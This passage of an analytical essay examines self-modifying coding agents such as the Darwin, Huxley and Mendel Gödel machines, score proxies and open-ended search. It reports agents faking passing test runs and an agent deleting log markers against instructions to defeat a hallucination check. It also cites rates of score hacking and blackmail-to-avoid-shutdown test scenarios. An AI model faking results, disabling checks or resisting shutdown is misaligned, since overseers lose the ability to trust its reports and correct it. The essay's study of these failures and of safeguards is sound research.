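Adding a second schedule does not ensure that the learner scores highest. If half the lifetimes start with the large reward on the right, the timetable robot averages only 60, but a robot that memorised both timetables and used its first reward to choose between them would average 99.6, still ahead of the learner's 98.8. If the large reward started on the left and moved after 30 trials instead of 50, this robot would score 84 and the learner 99.2. Soltoggio and Jones varied the time of the move by up to 15 trials, which removes the advantage of counting trials. Total reward over a lifetime is therefore the right goal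 for a T-maze robot, but reward over the few schedules that an experimenter tests is also a proxy for the ability to learn.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Self-modifying coding agents are among the current systems most similar to those in the robot experiments. A coding agent consists of a language model and the program around it, which supplies tools, instructions and a workflow. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents rewrote the surrounding program while the language model stayed the same. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark.

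The search starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. This modified copy, the child, then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, whatever its score. Only about half of the children in the SWE-bench run met this requirement, so self-modification often does serious damage.

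An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. Unlike the hesitant learner under truncation selection, a low scorer therefore stays in the archive and can still be selected later.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix problems in existing Python projects, and in Polyglot it must solve smaller exercises in several programming languages. They also ran three reduced versions of the system.

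| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last version shows how much the archive matters, but it is a poor test of deception because it keeps a bad modification even when the parent was better, which ordinary selection by score would not do. The version that always modifies the highest scorer is a better test. It roughly doubled the starting scores, so following the score worked fairly well here, but allowing other parents worked even better.

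The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks, so the eight-point advantage over this version is a difference of four tasks. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Repeated runs of both versions would make the comparison firmer. On the whole benchmark, the best agent's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, while the starting agent's barely changed. Choosing the agent with the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor one that was partly lucky or partly fitted to the chosen tasks, which is a mild form of Goodhart's law.

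The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two dips, at rounds 4 and 56. Each time, a child scored below its parent, but its later descendants outscored every earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the archive helped the search escape deceptive regions. The dips were measured in a current system and look much like the drops that Lehman and Miikkulainen found among the ancestors of communicating robots. The evidence is open to the same doubts, and the dips could also be noise, since an agent that solves 40% of tasks on average will often score six percentage points higher or lower on a sample of 60. Reversing the edits made at the dips, as in the Avida experiments, would show whether the later gains depended on them.

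The archive also helps when fitness is not deceptive. Several agents tried to add finer-grained file editing, and their versions differed greatly in performance. Many later improvements built on a version that replaced a piece of text only if it occurred exactly once. With an archive, a search can return to an older agent and build the same feature again in a different way.

### Does a good score predict good descendants?

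Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether high-scoring agents have high-scoring descendants. They took the trees of agents that such searches produce and compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin system and a similar one called SICA, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 when they gave more weight to agents with more test results. An agent's own score accounted for roughly 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

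These correlations are weak but positive. If the score were deceptive throughout, higher scores would go with worse descendants, so "uninformative" describes it better. Noise explains part of the weakness, because no predictor based on a few dozen tasks can correlate perfectly with anything.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's promise from its whole clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

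$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{n^{C}_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^{C}_{\text{success}}(a)+n^{C}_{\text{failure}}(a)}$$

The two counts are the tasks that agent *a* and all its descendants (its clade) have passed and failed, and CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose agent A passes six of ten tasks and its two children pass three each, while agent B passes four and its children pass six and seven. A's own score is higher, but its clade has passed 12 of 30 tasks and B's has passed 17. The system would therefore tend to choose B as the next parent. It draws at random from a distribution around each estimate, so agents with few results can also be chosen.

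This estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the estimate would not include the score it was meant to predict. Without the weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.51, only slightly higher than SICA's 0.44.

The better predictor improved the final agents only modestly. From a start of 40%, the Huxley system reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin system and 50.0% for SICA, which broke down partway through. The final scores are each two tasks apart. The saving in computing time was clearer, since the Darwin system used 2.4 times as many processor hours.

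A later experiment separates an agent's skill at a task from its skill at producing better agents. In the Darwin system, both skills involve programming, so improving one should improve the other. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the system to other tasks and let agents rewrite the part of their program that proposes modifications. They evolved agents to predict whether conferences would accept papers and to design rewards for robots, then moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

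The evolved agents and the original agent both scored zero on the new task at first. After 50 rounds, the original agent's best descendants still had a median score of zero, while the evolved agents' best descendants reached 0.63. Transferring only the part that proposes modifications gave 0.62, and transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.10. Because the starting scores were tied, selection on the new task's score could not have favored either kind of ancestor. This differs from the T-maze, where steps toward learning lowered fitness. The zeros may exaggerate the contrast, because the original agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format and so could not show any grading ability.

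The robot task in the same study comes closer to a fixed habit. The agents had to write a reward function that would train a simulated four-legged robot to raise its torso as high as possible. Jumping is the better solution, but training can settle on standing tall. A reward that measured the goal directly produced a score of 0.348. The evolved agents' rewards produced a median score of 0.372 over five runs and almost always made the robot jump. Rewarding the goal itself therefore worked less well than using a reward designed to lead to it. The difference is only about 7%, but it is a measured case of the second problem in modern reinforcement learning.

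*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well evolved agents carry over to other benchmarks. With a newer language model, the Huxley system's agent rose from 50.8% to 77.9% on the Polyglot programming benchmark but fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks in large projects. The fall could be noise in a small sample, but the 27-point gain on Polyglot brought no visible gain on SWE-bench Pro. The paper's own system reached 93.2% on Polyglot and also improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro. It differs from Huxley in how agents diagnose their failures. They compare several of an agent's attempts, or compare its attempt with one from another lineage.

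Liu and colleagues had an interest in finding weaknesses in their rival, and they acknowledge running few independent repetitions. Other results show better transfer. The best Huxley agent from a longer run on SWE-bench improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on unseen tasks, and the Darwin agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot. The Darwin agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. When run with two language models other than the one it had evolved with, it beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation, which seems generous for so small a gain.

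Liu and colleagues model an agent as a list of components that are each right or wrong. Every correction raises the agent's expected score, so the agent can improve without its expected score first falling. Neither their theory nor their simulation therefore bears on deception.

More elaborate search may also be less useful than these comparisons suggest. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that, with the noisy evaluations typical of the field, every automated search it tested picked agent designs that did worse than a simple majority vote. For finding mathematical bounds, the search space mattered far more than the search method. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that tuning the numerical settings of a single intermediate program often matched the best final score on mathematical tasks. An intermediate program can thus score poorly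 because nobody has tuned it, and its low score is then weak evidence against the idea behind it.

### Hacking the measure

The Darwin system also ran into the first problem. When its language model had a long record to read, the model sometimes made up a test run with passing results instead of running the tests. Zhang and colleagues had the system evolve agents that would not do this. The program added markers to the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points.

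After 150 rounds, one agent had the maximum score of 2.0, which it had reached after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer detect false reports. Another agent scored 1.67 by reducing the false reports themselves. A developer who picked the top scorer would have chosen the wrong agent, and a better search would not have helped, because the hacked solution did have the highest score. The archive still contained the agent that had reduced false reports, but only a person reading the code could identify it.

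*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that hacking became less common in one lineage of self-modifying agents, although selection on scores might be expected to encourage it. The researchers tested the agents on writing faster code for graphics processors, a kind of task that had played no part in selection. The starting agent hacked the score in 55% of cases, a later descendant in 39% and a still later one in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%.

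This result counts against the idea that optimising a proxy always corrupts behaviour. However, it comes from a single lineage, and the study could not identify which modifications caused the decline in hacking. The last agent still hacked about a third of the time. Since the grade never measured hacking, selecting on it does not guarantee that later descendants would keep hacking less.

### Training on the test

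A developer can also train a system on cases that resemble a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Anthropic with tests of "agentic misalignment". These tests place a model in a fictional dilemma, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They are a proxy for a much broader trait, whether the model behaves well in situations nobody has anticipated.

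The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Yet this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so a good test result had become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

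A quite different set of examples, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked better. Training on this set matched the best result on the tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. Having Claude revise each response to fit Anthropic's written principles mattered a great deal. Without that step, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%.

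The comparison between the two sets therefore doesn't isolate the effect of near versus distant examples, because the researchers also produced the responses in different ways. The audits are also a proxy, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they don't cover. Within those limits, the study directly measured a score improving in a current language model while the wider trait did not.

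Kutasov and colleagues' finding resembles Tonelli and Mouret's with Skinner-box robots, which could score perfectly on one assignment of lights to levers without being able to learn others. In both studies, success on a narrow set of training cases did not show whether the system had learned a general ability or only a narrow response. The resemblance to a fitness valley is much weaker. Training on advice to users improved behaviour elsewhere, so it could be called a stepping stone, but Kutasov and colleagues did not show that models had to score worse before they improved.

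### The case for dropping objectives

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman draw a far broader conclusion from novelty search and Picbreeder. They accept objectives for modest goals that are a short step away, but argue that for ambitious goals, measuring progress discards the necessary stepping stones. They advise collecting whatever is new and interesting and accepting that nobody can choose in advance where this will lead. Zhang and colleagues cite the book as one of the inspirations for their archive.

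The results from the coding agents support only part of this. The only reduced version of the Darwin system that ignored scores when choosing a parent did worst, though it also lacked an archive. The full system favoured high scorers as parents throughout, but letting lower scorers have children as well helped. The Huxley system relied on scores even more heavily, pooling results from whole families of agents, and did slightly better at lower cost. This suggests that the problem was judging an agent by its own score alone, which a developer can fix without giving up objectives.

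Dropping the objective without replacing it with something better also does nothing to prevent reward hacking. An agent that deletes the markers from its log is behaving in a new way, so novelty search could keep it. People would still need a standard for deciding which of the novel agents to use.

A newer argument for open-ended search concerns a network's internal representations rather than its score. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley conjecture that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to give it a "fractured entangled representation". The representation is fractured when the network handles related things separately, as if it had learned the two halves of a symmetrical face independently, and entangled when things that should be independent affect one another.

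Their evidence comes from Picbreeder. They took networks that users had bred, including the one that draws the skull, and used gradient descent to train networks of the same structure to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced nearly identical images, but the bred networks were far more orderly inside. Changing one connection in the bred skull network could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth opened, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture.

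If the conjecture holds for large models, two systems with the same score could differ greatly in what they can learn next, much as the two agents that scored zero on mathematics grading did. But the experiment covers only a few small networks that each draw one picture, so applying the conjecture to language models is still an extrapolation. Unlike the trained networks, the bred ones had no objective, had parents chosen by people, and grew gradually from simple beginnings. Any of these differences could have produced the order. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which takes up the hypothesis, notes that such flaws are largely invisible on ordinary test data. That would explain why good scores have not revealed them, but it also makes the conjecture hard to test.

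### The safety reply

The freedom that lets an open-ended search find unexpected stepping stones also makes its results hard to predict. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman made this point in a 2020 paper on the tension between control and creativity, even though Clune and Lehman are leading advocates of open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues argued in 2025 that systems that keep generating novelty are harder to predict, control and keep aligned with human aims, and that researchers should treat safety as a basic requirement for building them.

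A T-maze robot that visits the wrong arm harms nobody, so keeping it as a stepping stone takes only computing time. A software agent, however, might score low because it deletes files. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or hostile edit can persist in later descendants. If the archive never discards a working agent, the search can return to such an edit at any time. The archive also helps with oversight, because it records which modification led to which agent and lets people trace a fault to its origin.

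So far this reply rests more on argument than on measurement. None of these studies compared how predictable the two kinds of search are, and the agent that removed its markers came from a search with an explicit score, so pursuing an objective can produce surprises too. The reply is strongest against removing objectives altogether, because a developer would then have no stated aim to help them notice when a search has gone wrong.

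The developers of these systems have kept most of the control outside the agents. The Darwin agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and could not change the rules for choosing parents. In the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, agents could rewrite how they proposed improvements but not how the system selected or evaluated agents. The researchers describe this as a limit on self-improvement that also makes the system safer, and they have begun to experiment with letting agents change how parents are chosen. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) lists another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves the evaluators along with the agents. A changing evaluator might be harder to exploit than a fixed one, but it would also give people a less stable standard for guiding the system.

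Hiding the evaluation from the agents is a simpler precaution. Zhang and colleagues found that agents hacked the score more often when they could see the code that checked for imaginary tool use. But hiding the code did not solve the problem, since the agent that removed the markers had never seen it.
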